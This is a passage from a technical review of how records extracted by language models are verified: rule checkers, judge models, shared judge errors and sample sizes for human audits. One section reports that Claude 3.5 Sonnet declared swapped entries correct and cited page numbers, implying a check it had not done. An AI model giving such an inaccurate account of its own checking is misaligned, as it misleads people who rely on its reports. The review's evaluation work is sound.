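In the cache example, the model's record wrongly lists `cache_remove` as the operation that frees the entry and omits the two real calls to `free`. The scope stage reports the missing calls. The transition stage rejects the change of state because nothing in the code shows that `cache_remove` releases anything. A judge model that read the prose explanation missed the mistake because it relied on the same outdated comment as the original model.

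The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the researchers planted the kinds of error that the rules were written to find. For example, one planted error makes a step refer to a path that the record does not define, which is what the path stage checks for. If a model defined a path that does not exist in the code and then used it consistently, the error would pass this stage. The researchers argue that the planted errors are realistic because they match errors found in 3,000 unaltered records, but three judge models, not people, identified the errors in those records.

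The scope stage misses a third or more of the planted errors because it recognises only well-known memory functions such as `malloc` and `free`. It issues a warning, not an error, when an operation might be inside a function it cannot inspect, which kept false alarms near zero. The paper's text gives a recall of 91.5% for the coverage stage, but its listed results for the five types of flaw are all between 59% and 71%.

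Detection of assumptions and alias errors depends heavily on the judge model. GPT-4.1 found 20% to 47% of the planted assumptions and 17% to 33% of the alias errors. Mistral Large found at least 90% of the assumptions and raised false alarms in at most 12% of the records with a different planted error.

The researchers also had judge models perform all eight stages on the same records. VERA's fixed rules usually did better, but Mistral Large clearly beat the parser and the rules on scope and coverage errors. It found 98% to 100% of the scope errors and 94% to 100% of the coverage errors, with at most 2% false alarms. It raised many more false alarms about paths, dead code and verdicts, up to 26%. The structured record may therefore be as useful as the rules, since it also gives a judge model specific claims to check.

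### Do judge models miss 87% of flawed explanations?

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* claims that judge models reading free-form explanations miss 86.8% of the records in which VERA finds an error. This figure is reliable only if VERA's findings are correct, and no person checked whether the flagged records contained errors.

In addition, VERA examined the structured records, while the judge models read free-prose explanations by the models that produced those records. A model could leave an operation out of the record but mention it in the prose, in which case the judge would be right to find nothing wrong.

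The paper's agreement table does not support a miss rate as high as 86.8% either. The table below gives the highest possible miss rates, assuming that in every disagreement VERA found an error and the judge model did not. For GPT-4.1, the highest possible rate is 61 ÷ (61 + 32) ≈ 66%.

| Judge model | Neither found an error | Both found an error | They disagreed | Highest possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
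| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 32% | 61% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 20% | 72% | 78% |
| Mistral Large | 5% | 38% | 55% | 59% |

VERA also flags most records. Its agreement with the different judges implies that it found an error in roughly nine of every ten. A judge that ignored mere omissions and bookkeeping errors would therefore appear to miss many errors. When the researchers asked the judge models to look for VERA's eight categories in the prose, the judges flagged nearly everything too.

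Some of VERA's findings are clearly right. In one record, Claude Sonnet 5 set a pointer to NULL and used it in the next step, but reported that the code had no NULL pointer flaw. VERA flagged the contradiction, while a judge model rated the analysis correct. To learn how often this happens, experts would have to read a random sample of the cases where VERA and the judge disagree.

### Paraphrases, assumptions and wrong sources

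Rules that match words can miss facts that a source words in an unexpected way. *ORCHID* (2026) describes a database of thermodynamic measurements in which each record should state the material's phases, such as liquid or a particular crystal structure. A rule downgraded records whose phase field was empty. In a sample of 15 values from these records, the source paper gave the phases for 12, but in prose that the rule could not connect to the value.

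A claim that something is absent is even harder to check, because there is no passage to quote. The survey *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) required quotations for values that a model had drafted from research papers, but could not require them for statements that a paper does not report something. The researchers checked those with targeted searches of the papers. A search can miss a fact stated in other words, so finding nothing is weaker evidence than a quotation.

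A rule also cannot test an assumption that nobody has written down. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) prompts a model to state its premises and trace each test through the code before reaching a conclusion. On one pair of changes to the web framework Django, this led the model to notice tests that would fail, which it had missed when it reasoned freely. A reviewer can see the stated premises, but still has to check them.

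*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes EVIDENT, a system that examines warnings about possible bugs in Android drivers. A language model reconstructs the missing context around a warning and writes its assumptions as code, and a conventional analysis program decides whether the warning is justified. If the model invents a limit on an input, a validation step can reject that limit. When the researchers let the model make the final decision instead, it removed no more false alarms and sometimes dismissed confirmed bugs.

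If the source itself is wrong, the error will pass most checks. For example, a misprint that gave MgB2 a transition temperature of 93 K could pass the first four of Lu's checks. Only the comparison with other papers could reveal it, and that comparison is impossible for a compound that appears in a single paper.

Wang's database of plants and animals has this problem throughout, because a Qwen model wrote the encyclopedia entries the records come from. If an entry describes a poisonous plant as harmless, the record can quote it exactly and pass a mechanical check. Wang marks the toxicity fields for priority review, but all 5.5 million records were still awaiting human review at release.

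## Can a second model check the first?

A mechanical check can confirm that "39 K" appears in an article, but not that the article gives it as the transition temperature of MgB2. A judge model can check this by reading the article, and it costs far less than a person. But the judge is also a language model, so it can accept wrong records, reject correct ones and repeat the mistakes of the model it checks.

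### Four ways to use a second model

| What the second model receives | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The record and the sentence quoted as evidence | Decides whether the sentence supports the record | It cannot see the rest of the document |
| The record and the whole source | Decides whether the source supports the record | It may overlook details in a long document |
| The source alone | Extracts its own record, which a program compares with the first one | Both models may misread the source in the same way |
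| The source and the output of another tool | Reaches a verdict with the tool's findings in view | It may trust a false finding |

A judge given only the evidence sentence uses the least compute, but it rejects some correct records. For example, one sentence of an article might contain the name MgB2, and the next might read "the sample became superconducting at 39 K". The second sentence alone doesn't identify the material, so Lu gave the judges of the superconductor database the whole paper.

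When two models extract facts separately, neither sees the other's answer, so neither can simply agree with it. Comparing their answers can also reveal a fact that one model left out. A judge that sees only one model's extracted records has nothing to point it to the omission. *HyperLogic* (2026), a set of Chinese logic puzzles, produces its answer key this way. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each translate a puzzle into formal rules, and a conventional program works out the answers from each translation. A human expert then reviews both translations even when the answers agree, because the two models may have misread the puzzle in the same way.

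### Two judges and 500 superconductor records

The audit of the superconductor database in November 2026 used two judges from the Chinese company DeepSeek, V4.1-Flash and the larger V4-Pro. Neither was used to build the database, which came from a MiniMax model. Lu sampled 500 of the 3,137 records in proportion to material family and temperature range. For each record, the judges were asked whether the value was in the paper and whether the text was about the material named in the record. A record passed if both answers were yes.

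| Result | V4.1-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The value is in the paper | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| The text is about the material | 94.6% | 93.8% |
| Both (95% confidence interval) | 93.4% (90.9–95.3%) | 91.8% (89.1–93.9%) |

The judges also had to say whether each value was measured or calculated, but this did not affect whether the record passed.

V4.1-Flash refused 33 records, all of which had passed the mechanical checks. For 16 of them, it could not find the value in the paper as the record stated it. Examples include:

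| Record | What the paper gives |
|---|---|
| BaFe2As2, 29 K | A figure for the whole family of related compounds |
| Niobium, 0.55 K | The temperature for a junction, not for niobium itself |
| MgB2 with added GaP, 0.8 K | An increase of 0.8 K in the transition temperature |
| CuH2, 40 K | A temperature above 40 K |

In the other 17 records, the value was in the paper, but the judge did not confirm that the text was about the right material, and in seven of these it gave no clear verdict. A search for the number would accept many of these records, so the judges added something to the mechanical checks.

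However, 93.4% is the share of records that one model accepted, and the share that are correct may be higher or lower. The judge may have refused some correct records. One refused record gave a calculated temperature for a compound of caesium, molybdenum and sulphur, although the audit's own rules count calculated values as correct. The judge may also have accepted wrong records. Lu read the refused records by hand but reports no similar check on a sample of the accepted ones. The confidence interval accounts only for chance in drawing the 500 records, not for the judge's mistakes.

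A judge could also answer yes to both questions for the mistaken record of bulk FeSe at 109 K, because the paper contains the number and is about FeSe.

The paper gives two different figures for how often the judges agreed. The text reports agreement on 470 records, but the paper also reports that both judges accepted 453, both rejected 27 and they split on 20, which makes 480 agreements. The acceptance rates support 480. V4.1-Flash accepted 467 records and V4-Pro accepted 459. Subtracting the 453 that both accepted leaves 14 accepted only by V4.1-Flash and 6 only by V4-Pro, which matches the 20 splits. Two judges can reject the same record for different reasons, so the 470 probably counts only the records on which they gave identical answers to both questions. The paper reports 30 differences in those answers.

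Agreement on 96% of records would be stronger evidence if the two judge models came from different developers. Models from one company may share training data and methods, and so miss the same errors. Lu likewise says that agreement between the two models doesn't guarantee that the records are correct.

### How many errors does a judge find?

Researchers can test a checking model directly by giving it records with known errors. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, as part of a scoping review, which maps the research on a broad topic. One researcher had extracted data by hand from documents about health and urban planning. In autumn 2024, the team planted 39 errors in the data for ten of these documents and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the data with the original documents.

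| Planted error | Number planted | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong publication year | 10 | 1 |
| Wrong type of policy objective | 7 | 0 |
| Entries swapped between two columns | 8 | 0 |
| Entries swapped between rows | 10 | 0 |
| Unrelated sentence inserted | 4 | 1 |

Swapping rows creates association errors between documents, which a judge should be able to catch. Claude found none of the swaps. It reported that the entries were correct and cited page numbers for them, so a user would have had good reason to think it had checked.

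Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and the task was harder than it needed to be because the model received five documents at a time, along with a table of many fields and long instructions. A current model that checked one record against one document would probably find more, but these results cannot show how much more.

In a test from October 2026, *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) used newer models to look for false statements in the documentation of a personal software project. Many were stale, meaning that they were true until the project changed. Here the documentation corresponds to the extracted records, and the project's files correspond to the source. The project contained 47 known stale statements and 20 planted errors, and three Claude models each searched it three times.

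| Model | Stale statements found | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26% | 65% |

Opus found fewer stale statements than Sonnet, perhaps because it had Haiku read the files. In every run, at least 93% of the problems the model reported were real.

All three models did much better on the planted errors than on the real ones, so a developer who had tested only with planted errors would have overestimated the models. The difference probably comes from the kinds of error planted. The models found a wrong schedule in all 27 attempts, because another file directly contradicted it, but found a wrong description of what a script does in only 6 of 18. The real errors may also be too easy to find, since a model had already found 22 of the 47 stale statements in an earlier search. The test covers one person's project,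 so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

Researchers can also compare a judge with an expert on real records. In *A Multi-Stage Validation Framework for Trustworthy Large-scale Clinical Information Extraction*, Mahbub, Dams and colleagues (2026) used the small model Llama 3.1 8B to extract diagnoses of substance use disorders from 919,783 notes of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. A larger model, gpt-oss-20b, judged the notes where Llama had found a diagnosis but the visit record had no matching diagnosis code. A clinical psychologist then reviewed 100 of these notes.

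On the diagnoses without a code, the judge and the psychologist agreed 88% of the time. Their AC1, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.80. The paper also reports 92% agreement and an AC1 of 0.91, but those figures include the substances for which Llama had extracted nothing.

An AC1 of 0.80 is less impressive when most of the extractions are right. By the psychologist's strict standard, about 78% of Llama's answers in the sample were right. If that share holds for the diagnoses without a code, a judge that accepted every answer would have agreed with the psychologist in 78% of cases, with an AC1 of about 0.7. The agreement figures also count wrong acceptances and wrong refusals together, so they do not show how many of Llama's errors the judge caught.

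The judge was slightly too generous overall. Llama's F1 score for partial matches was 0.82 when measured against the judge's answers and 0.78 against the psychologist's. On stimulants, though, the judge was often too strict. It sometimes rejected a diagnosis of amphetamine use disorder because the diagnosis mentioned only a "stimulant", although the note named the drug elsewhere.

### How often does a judge reject correct claims?

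In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) tested how well one model could check another's medical claims. GPT-5.4 first answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines from memory. The system split the answers into single claims, and GPT-4.1-mini compared each claim with five passages from the guidelines. The researchers ran the whole process three times under four search settings, then audited all 606 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had marked as refuted.

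| Audit result | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| The claim agrees with the guideline, so the judge was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| Another source supports the claim, and the guideline does not contradict it | 50 | 8% |
| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Fewer than half of the refuted claims were real errors. The same claim often came up in several runs or settings, and the share is even lower when each claim is counted once. The 606 cases contain 160 distinct claims, of which 59 (37%) were real errors and 75 were mistakes by the judge.

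A database that deleted every record its judge refuted could therefore lose a lot of correct data. Automatic correction can do even more damage. The cardiology system rewrote refuted claims, and in 15 of the 75 cases where the judge was wrong, it turned a correct claim into a false one.

The accepted claims appear to be much more accurate. A doctor reviewed 100 of them without seeing the models' verdicts and found 5 errors. Masimov and colleagues adjusted for how they had chosen the 100 and estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%).

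A low error rate among accepted claims does not mean that the judge found most of the errors, because most claims were right to begin with. The researchers project that about 452 of the 14,274 accepted claims were wrong. If that total and the 606 refuted claims come from the same round of checking, the judge caught

284 ÷ (284 + 452) ≈ 39%

of the errors. The uncertainty is large. With the ends of the confidence interval in place of 452, the share ranges from 23% to 75%.

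### Does a judge trust other tools too much?

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) used code to test whether a judge does better when it has the results of a mechanical check. They built a static analyser, which examines code without running it, to write notes on each risky operation in a function. The notes listed the checks that protected the operation and any that were missing. Language models then decided whether the function was vulnerable.

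Some of the notes were deliberately false, although the models had the code and could have compared the notes with it. These notes were either false assurances that a missing check was present or false alarms that an existing check was missing. For example, one false assurance was that line 12 made sure a number was not negative, when that line contained only `return -1;`.

The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. The researchers repeated the test on seven newer models from four companies. False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of the seven, by 13 to 19 percentage points.

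False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any model. They helped deepseek-chat, which correctly cleared 79% of the repaired functions after a false alarm, compared with 67% with true notes. Its answers suggest that an alarm about a missing check led it to search for the check and find it, while an assurance gave it a reason not to look. It disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

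In a separate test, deepseek-chat checked each claim in the notes against the code. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, but also 45% of the true warnings, so the extra step can discard good evidence.

Liu and Gao then added this step before the main verdict and showed the model which claims the code contradicted. On new functions with false assurances, deepseek-chat's detection rate rose from 54% to 66%, and qwen-plus's rose from 78% to 84%, though the second increase could be chance. Changing the instructions to present the assurances as claims still to verify was less reliable. It raised detection by 18 points on the functions used to choose that wording, but only from 38% to 45% on other functions, which could also be chance.

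The study did not cover extraction from documents, but the same problem could arise there. If the judge's prompt includes the fact that a quotation passed a mechanical check, the judge may check less carefully whether the quotation supports the value. The simplest precaution is to leave that result out of the prompt. This may reduce accuracy only slightly, since a full set of true notes raised accuracy in the code test by only about 2 points.

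### When both models make the same mistake

Two judges are most useful when they make different mistakes. Suppose each judge misses a share *m* of the wrong records, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both judges always miss the same records. The share of wrong records that both miss is

*m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*).

If each judge misses 10% and the misses are independent, both miss 0.1² = 1% of the wrong records. If the correlation is 0.5, both miss

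0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055,

or 5.5%. The table shows the effect on 1,000 wrong records.

| Correlation | Wrong records that one judge misses | Wrong records that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 100 | about 33 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 55 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second judge still catches nearly half of the errors the first one misses. But 55 errors remain, rather than the 10 that a developer who assumed independence would expect.

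Two models can make the same mistakes because they are alike or because the material is hard for any model. Using a judge from another developer helps only with the first cause. In the cache example, the same outdated comment misled both the original model and the judge.

The cardiology study measured a different kind of shared mistake, the rejection of correct claims. Masimov and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same prompt and passages as GPT-4.1-mini and had it rejudge the claims that GPT-4.1-mini had refuted. GPT-5.4 repeated 113 of the 235 mistaken refutations (48%). It refuted 11 of 300 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had accepted (3.7%), and at that rate it would have repeated only about 9 of the 235 mistakes.

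Part of this overlap may come from the set-up. If the search found the wrong passages, both judges had the same poor evidence. Both models are from OpenAI, and GPT-5.4 had written the answers it was judging. A fairer test of independence would use a judge from another company and a new search.

Even so, errors were more common among the accepted claims that the second judge, GPT-5.4, disputed. The doctor found errors in 3 of those 11 claims, but in only 2 of the other 89.

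The documentation test shows how far misses can overlap. All nine runs missed the same 12 of the 47 stale statements. If every statement had been equally hard to find and the runs had been independent, the expected number would have been

47 × 0.504³ × 0.589³ × 0.738³ ≈ 0.5,

where the three decimals are the average shares that Sonnet, Opus and Haiku missed. Repeating the best model had the same limit. Three independent runs of Sonnet should together have missed about 6 statements, but they missed 17. Some of the 12 were probably hard because the evidence was hard to reach. The runs missed 3 of the 5 statements that only the project's change history could show to be false, but only 7 of the 37 that another current file contradicted.

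All nine runs used models from Anthropic, so the test cannot show how much a different developer's model would have helped. Other studies suggest that changing developers is not a complete solution. In the study of memory bugs described earlier, models from several developers raised many of the same false alarms. In *HyperLogic*, seven models from seven developers made similar kinds of error, though not necessarily on the same puzzles. Between 50% and 64% of each model's errors came from listing too many or too few possible cases, and six of the seven left out valid cases far more often than they added invalid ones.

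The two superconductor judges refused the same 27 records, while independent refusals at their rates would overlap on only about 3. This overlap is harder to interpret because two good judges should refuse the same records if those records are wrong. The shared mistakes that matter most are wrong records that both judges accepted. To estimate how many there are, an expert would have to read some of the 453 records in which Lu's judges both found nothing wrong.

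## How many records must people check?

The number of records an expert must check depends mainly on how precise the accuracy estimate must be, and hardly at all on the size of the database. Suppose an expert compares a random sample of records with their sources and finds that 93% are correct. Another random sample would give a slightly different figure. The expert can use a sample-size calculation to find how many records to check to keep such differences within a chosen limit.

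### The usual formula

Let *p* be the true share of correct records in the database, and count a correct record as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The variance of a single random record, a measure of how far it tends to fall from the average, is *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent records divides the variance by *n*, and the square root of the result is the standard error. In a large sample, the share of correct records falls within 1.96 standard errors of *p* about 95% of the time. This gives the margin of error,

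*E* = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95%. Solving for *n* gives the sample size:

*n* = *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *E*².

| Expected share correct | Margin of error | Calculation | Records to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 points | 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² | 385 |
| 80% | 6 points | 1.96² × 0.16 ÷ 0.06² | 171 |
| 95% | 1 point | 1.96² × 0.0475 ÷ 0.01² | 1,825 |

The formula requires a guess at *p*, which is the number the audit is meant to find. An auditor with no estimate can use 50%, because *p*(1 − *p*) is largest there and the sample will be big enough whatever the true value is. Schwethelm and colleagues used the 171 figure for their discharge summaries.

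An audit of an accurate database needs a narrower margin of error to be useful. If 5% of the records are wrong, checking 73 records gives a margin of 5 points, but the auditor would learn only that the error rate is between 0% and 10%. Narrowing the margin to 1 point takes 25 times as many records, because the formula squares the margin.

### Does a larger database need a larger sample?

The size of the database does not appear in the formula. A random record provides the same information about the error rate whether it comes from ten thousand records or six million. Size matters only when the sample is a sizeable part of the database, because the auditor has then read much of what there was to find out. For a database of *N* records, the corrected sample size is

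*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) ÷ *N*).

| Records in the database | Sample for *p* = 50%, margin 5 points | Sample for *p* = 95%, margin 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 million (the size of Starling's output) | 385 | 1,825 |
| 3,137 (the size of Lu's database) | about 343 | about 1,154 |
| 300 | about 169 | about 258 |

Marchesin and Silvello (2024), in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, tested this on three knowledge graphs, which are databases of short facts such as "the Red Wings' home city is Detroit". Roughly 90% of the facts in each graph were correct. In each of 1,000 simulated audits, they drew random facts in small batches until the margin of error fell to 5 percentage points. The audits needed an average of 116 facts for the graph with 1,860 facts, 132 for the one with about 3 million, and 131 for the one with about 101 million. The correctness labels for the two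 large graphs were artificial, but that does not affect the comparison of sizes.

### When nearly every record is correct

Auditors usually report a 95% confidence interval, a range computed by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. The simplest version, the Wald interval, is the observed share plus or minus the margin of error, with the observed share used for *p*. It fails when the observed share is close to 100%. If all 30 records in a sample are correct, *p*(1 − *p*) is 1 × 0 = 0, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though the unchecked records may contain errors.

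Ojha and Talukdar (*KGEval*, 2016) collected human judgements on 1,386 facts from YAGO2, a knowledge graph of general knowledge, and found 99.2% of them correct. When Marchesin and Silvello simulated audits of these facts, the 95% Wald interval contained the true accuracy in only 20% of runs. The stopping rule explains most of the failures. Each audit checked at least 30 facts and ended once the margin of error was small enough. The first 30 facts contain no errors about 79% of the time (0.992³⁰), which gives a margin of zero, so the audit stops immediately.

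The Wilson interval avoids this by turning the question round. For every possible true rate *p*, it uses the standard error that *p* itself would produce, and it keeps each *p* that lies within 1.96 of those standard errors from the observed share. If *p̂* is the observed share, the interval is

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*).

The first three rows of the table are examples from Marchesin and Silvello in which the true accuracy was 90%. The last row gives the number of superconductor records that Lu's first judge accepted.

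| Correct records | Wald interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 30 | 100–100% | 88.7–100% |
| 53 of 55 | 91.6–101.2% | 87.7–99.0% |
| 126 of 140 | 85.2–94.8% | 83.9–94.0% |
| 467 of 500 | 91.2–95.6% | 90.9–95.3% |

The first two Wald intervals miss the true 90%, and the second extends past 100%. With 500 records and 33 refusals, the choice of method hardly matters. The Wilson interval is more reliable, but it took 23% more annotation time than the Wald interval on the YAGO2 facts, where the Wald interval was usually wrong.

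Lu reports the Wilson interval without correcting for the size of the database. The 500 records were 16% of the total, and the correction would make the interval about 8% narrower.

### A sample with no errors

When a sample contains no errors, an exact bound is easy to calculate. Suppose an expert checks 49 records and finds all of them correct, as happened with a set of accepted chemistry records that the next section describes. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of 49 correct records in a row is (1 − *e*)⁴⁹. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

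(1 − *e*)⁴⁹ = 0.05, so *e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/49) ≈ 5.9%.

A database in which one record in 17 is wrong could therefore produce a sample of 49 with no errors. That error rate is a one-sided upper bound, which puts the whole 5% risk on the upper end. A two-sided interval splits the risk between both ends and allows an error rate of up to 7.3%.

Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same answer as the one-sided bound (3 ÷ 49 ≈ 6.1%) and is easier to remember. An auditor needs 299 records without an error to show that fewer than 1% of records are wrong, and 2,995 to show that fewer than 0.1% are.

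### Records that fail together

All these formulas assume that the records are independent. Records from one document often aren't, because a badly scanned table or an unusual abbreviation can cause errors in several of them at once. An auditor who picks 50 documents and checks 10 records from each learns less than one who picks 500 records at random from the whole database.

The intracluster correlation, *ρ*, measures how strongly records from the same document fail together. It is 0 for independent records and 1 if all the records from a document are right or wrong together. The sum of *m* records has *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, each *ρ* times as large as a variance. Clustering therefore multiplies the variance of the average by

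1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*.

Statisticians call this the design effect. With ten records per document and a correlation of 0.2, it is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so 500 records provide as much information as 500 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 179 independent ones. If 467 of the 500 were correct, the Wilson interval would widen from 90.9–95.3% to 88.8–96.2%.

Marchesin and Silvello recommend using this smaller number, the effective sample size, in the Wilson formula. They tested the adjustment on facts about genes and diseases, to which they assigned artificial errors that depended on how many facts the database held about each gene or disease. Without the adjustment, up to two and a half times as many intervals were unreliable, and some estimates were 14% away from the true accuracy.

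### How many records per document?

Checking several records from one document can still be the better choice, because finding and understanding the document takes time. Gao, Li and colleagues (2019) built their method in *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation* on this observation. To check a fact about Michael Jordan, an annotator must first work out whether it concerns the basketball player or the computer scientist. After that, a second fact about the same man is quicker to check. Gao, Li and colleagues estimate that it takes about 45 seconds to identify each entity (the person or thing a fact is about) and 25 seconds to check each fact. At those rates, 50 facts about 50 different entities take 58 minutes to check, while 50 facts about 11 entities take 29 minutes.

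Auditors have to weigh the time saved against the information lost. The example below applies the same two time figures to documents, with a correlation of 0.2. The last column is the time per record multiplied by the design effect.

| Records per document | Seconds per record | Design effect | Seconds per independent record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 1.0 | 70 |
| 2 | 47.5 | 1.2 | 57 |
| 3 | 40 | 1.4 | 56 |
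| 5 | 34 | 1.8 | 61 |
| 10 | 29.5 | 2.8 | 83 |

Checking three records per document takes the least total time here, and checking ten takes longer than checking one. In general, the best number is close to √((*c*₁/*c*₂) × (1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*), where *c*₁ is the time to open a document and *c*₂ is the time to check a record. If an expert needs ten minutes to find their way around a scientific paper, the best number rises to about ten.

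The method of Gao and colleagues, two-stage weighted cluster sampling, works as follows:

1. Draw entities at random, giving each a chance proportional to its number of facts.
2. Check a few random facts about each entity, or all of them if there are only a few.
3. Calculate the share of correct facts for each entity and average these shares.

The weighting in the first step keeps the average unbiased. An entity with 100 facts is 100 times as likely to enter the sample as an entity with one, so every fact counts equally. In simulations, checking around five facts per entity took the least work.

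| Knowledge graph | Share correct | Simple random sampling | Two-stage sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOVIE (films and actors) | about 90% | 3.53 hours | 1.40 hours |
| NELL (sport) | 91% | 2.30 hours | 1.85 hours |
| YAGO2 | 99% | 0.45 hours | 0.44 hours |

The 60% saving on MOVIE comes from one run of each method with real annotators, so part of it may be luck. The other rows are averages over 1,000 simulated runs. On YAGO2 there was almost nothing to save, because both methods needed only 20 to 30 facts.

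Ojha and Talukdar had tried to save time another way, by having a program infer some judgements from others. If an annotator confirms that the Joe Louis Arena is the home stadium of the Red Wings, the program infers that the arena is a stadium and the Red Wings are a sports team. Gao and colleagues object that a wrong inference can spread to other facts and bias the estimate by an unknown amount. The inference method also needed more annotation time than theirs. It took 2.3 hours on NELL and 3.17 hours on YAGO2, plus more than 12 hours of computing for each.

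### Using model verdicts to group the facts

Auditors can also check fewer records by dividing them into groups, called strata, and sampling each group separately. Suppose 80% of the records belong to an easy group that is 99% correct, and the rest to a difficult group that is 50% correct. Overall, 89.2% are correct, and simple random sampling needs 149 records for a margin of error of 5 percentage points. If auditors instead sample each group in proportion to its size, they need only 90, because they can't draw too many difficult records by chance.

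Such groups are hard to find before anyone has checked the records. Gao and colleagues grouped the entities in NELL by their number of facts, which did not save time (1.90 hours instead of 1.85). Grouping them by their true accuracy, which a real auditor would not know, cut the time to 1.04 hours.

In *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026) used language models to form the groups. Several models judged each fact, and a program grouped entities by their average verdict. People then checked a sample from every group, and only their judgements entered the accuracy estimate. This reduced annotation costs by 11% to 54% compared with using no groups or grouping by the structure of the graph. When the researchers estimated accuracy directly from the models' verdicts, the result was off by as much as 45%. When the verdicts are used only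 to form groups, wrong ones make the audit less efficient but don't bias its result.

For very large databases, even having language models judge every fact takes a lot of computation. Marchesin and colleagues had the language models judge only 0.25% of the facts and trained a smaller model to imitate them on the rest, with similar results.

### What the 95% refers to

When a 95% interval runs from 90.9% to 95.3%, the 95% describes how often the method produces an interval containing the true rate over many samples. Marchesin and Silvello (2025), in *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation*, point out that it is a mistake to read it as the chance that the true rate lies between those two numbers, because a particular interval either contains the true rate or doesn't.

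A credible interval can be read that way, but it requires a prior, which specifies how plausible each accuracy was before the audit. With a prior that treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, 49 correct records out of 49 give a 95% probability that the error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%. This is close to the exact bound, though the two have different meanings. An auditor with results from similar databases could use a more informative prior and check fewer records, but this could understate the error rate if the new database is worse than the old ones.

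Marchesin and Silvello avoid choosing a single prior by calculating intervals from several at once and stopping the audit when any interval is narrow enough. They report that this reduces annotation costs by up to 47% when the required margin is small. The choice of prior then depends partly on the data, which makes a literal reading of the 95% less justified.

### An application to entity linking

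Entity linking connects a phrase in a text to an entry in a standard vocabulary, such as a disease name to its medical code. In *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality*, Martinelli, Marchesin and Silvello (2026) audited 11,184 links that a program had made in abstracts about the gut and the brain. They divided the links into five strata by subject and grouped those with the same wording. They then drew a sample of the groups and checked up to five links from each. They counted a link to an overly general entry as wrong.

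Experts checked 2,749 links in 797 minutes, and the estimated accuracy was 91.5%, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. A link took 13 seconds on average if it had the same wording as the previous one and 25 seconds if the wording was new. Martinelli and colleagues calculated from these times that checking the same links in random order would have taken about 1,125 minutes, so grouping them by wording saved 29% of the time.

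That comparison holds the number of links fixed, so it does not support the paper's claim that the method achieved the same precision in less time. By the usual formula, about 134 links drawn at random would give a margin of error of 4.7 points at this accuracy, and checking them would take about 55 minutes.

Clustering cannot explain such a large difference. The 2,749 links came from 1,044 groups. Even if all the links in a group were right or wrong together, the sample would be as informative as about 1,044 independent links, which would give a margin of roughly 1.7 points. The published margin is probably too wide, and the experts could have stopped much earlier.

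### An audit enlarged from 200 notes to 600

The audit in *Dementia-R1* shows why the number of documents matters as well as the number of values. In the first round, a clinician checked three dementia scores in each of 200 medical notes, and 98.5% of the 600 values were correct. The second round, which gave the 98.17% mentioned earlier, also covered 600 values, but they came from 600 notes, with one score from each.

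The stated purpose of the second round was to rule out an effect of sample size, but it used the same number of values as the first. It did improve on the first round in that the values no longer came three to a note. If values from the same note had a correlation of 0.2, the design effect in the first round would have been 1.4, so its 600 values would have been equivalent to about 429 independent ones. The Wilson interval for accuracy in the second round is 96.7–99.0%, which corresponds to an error rate of 1.0–3.3%.

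| Score | Correct | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Mental State Examination | 194 of 200 | 97.0% | 93.6–98.6% |
| Global Deterioration Scale | 196 of 200 | 98.0% | 95.0–99.2% |
| Clinical Dementia Rating | 199 of 200 | 99.5% | 97.2–99.9% |
| All three | 589 of 600 | 98.2% | 96.7–99.0% |

With only 200 values per score, the difference between six errors and one could be chance. To get a given margin for every field or document type, an auditor has to apply the formula to each one separately.

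The overall figure also weights the three scores equally, although the Clinical Dementia Rating, which had the fewest errors, appears much less often in the patients' notes than the other two. The accuracy across all the extracted scores may therefore be slightly lower. Four of the 11 errors were scores that the model had missed, so the sample included fields the model had left blank. Because the paper does not report how many, the error rate among the scores the model did enter is unknown.

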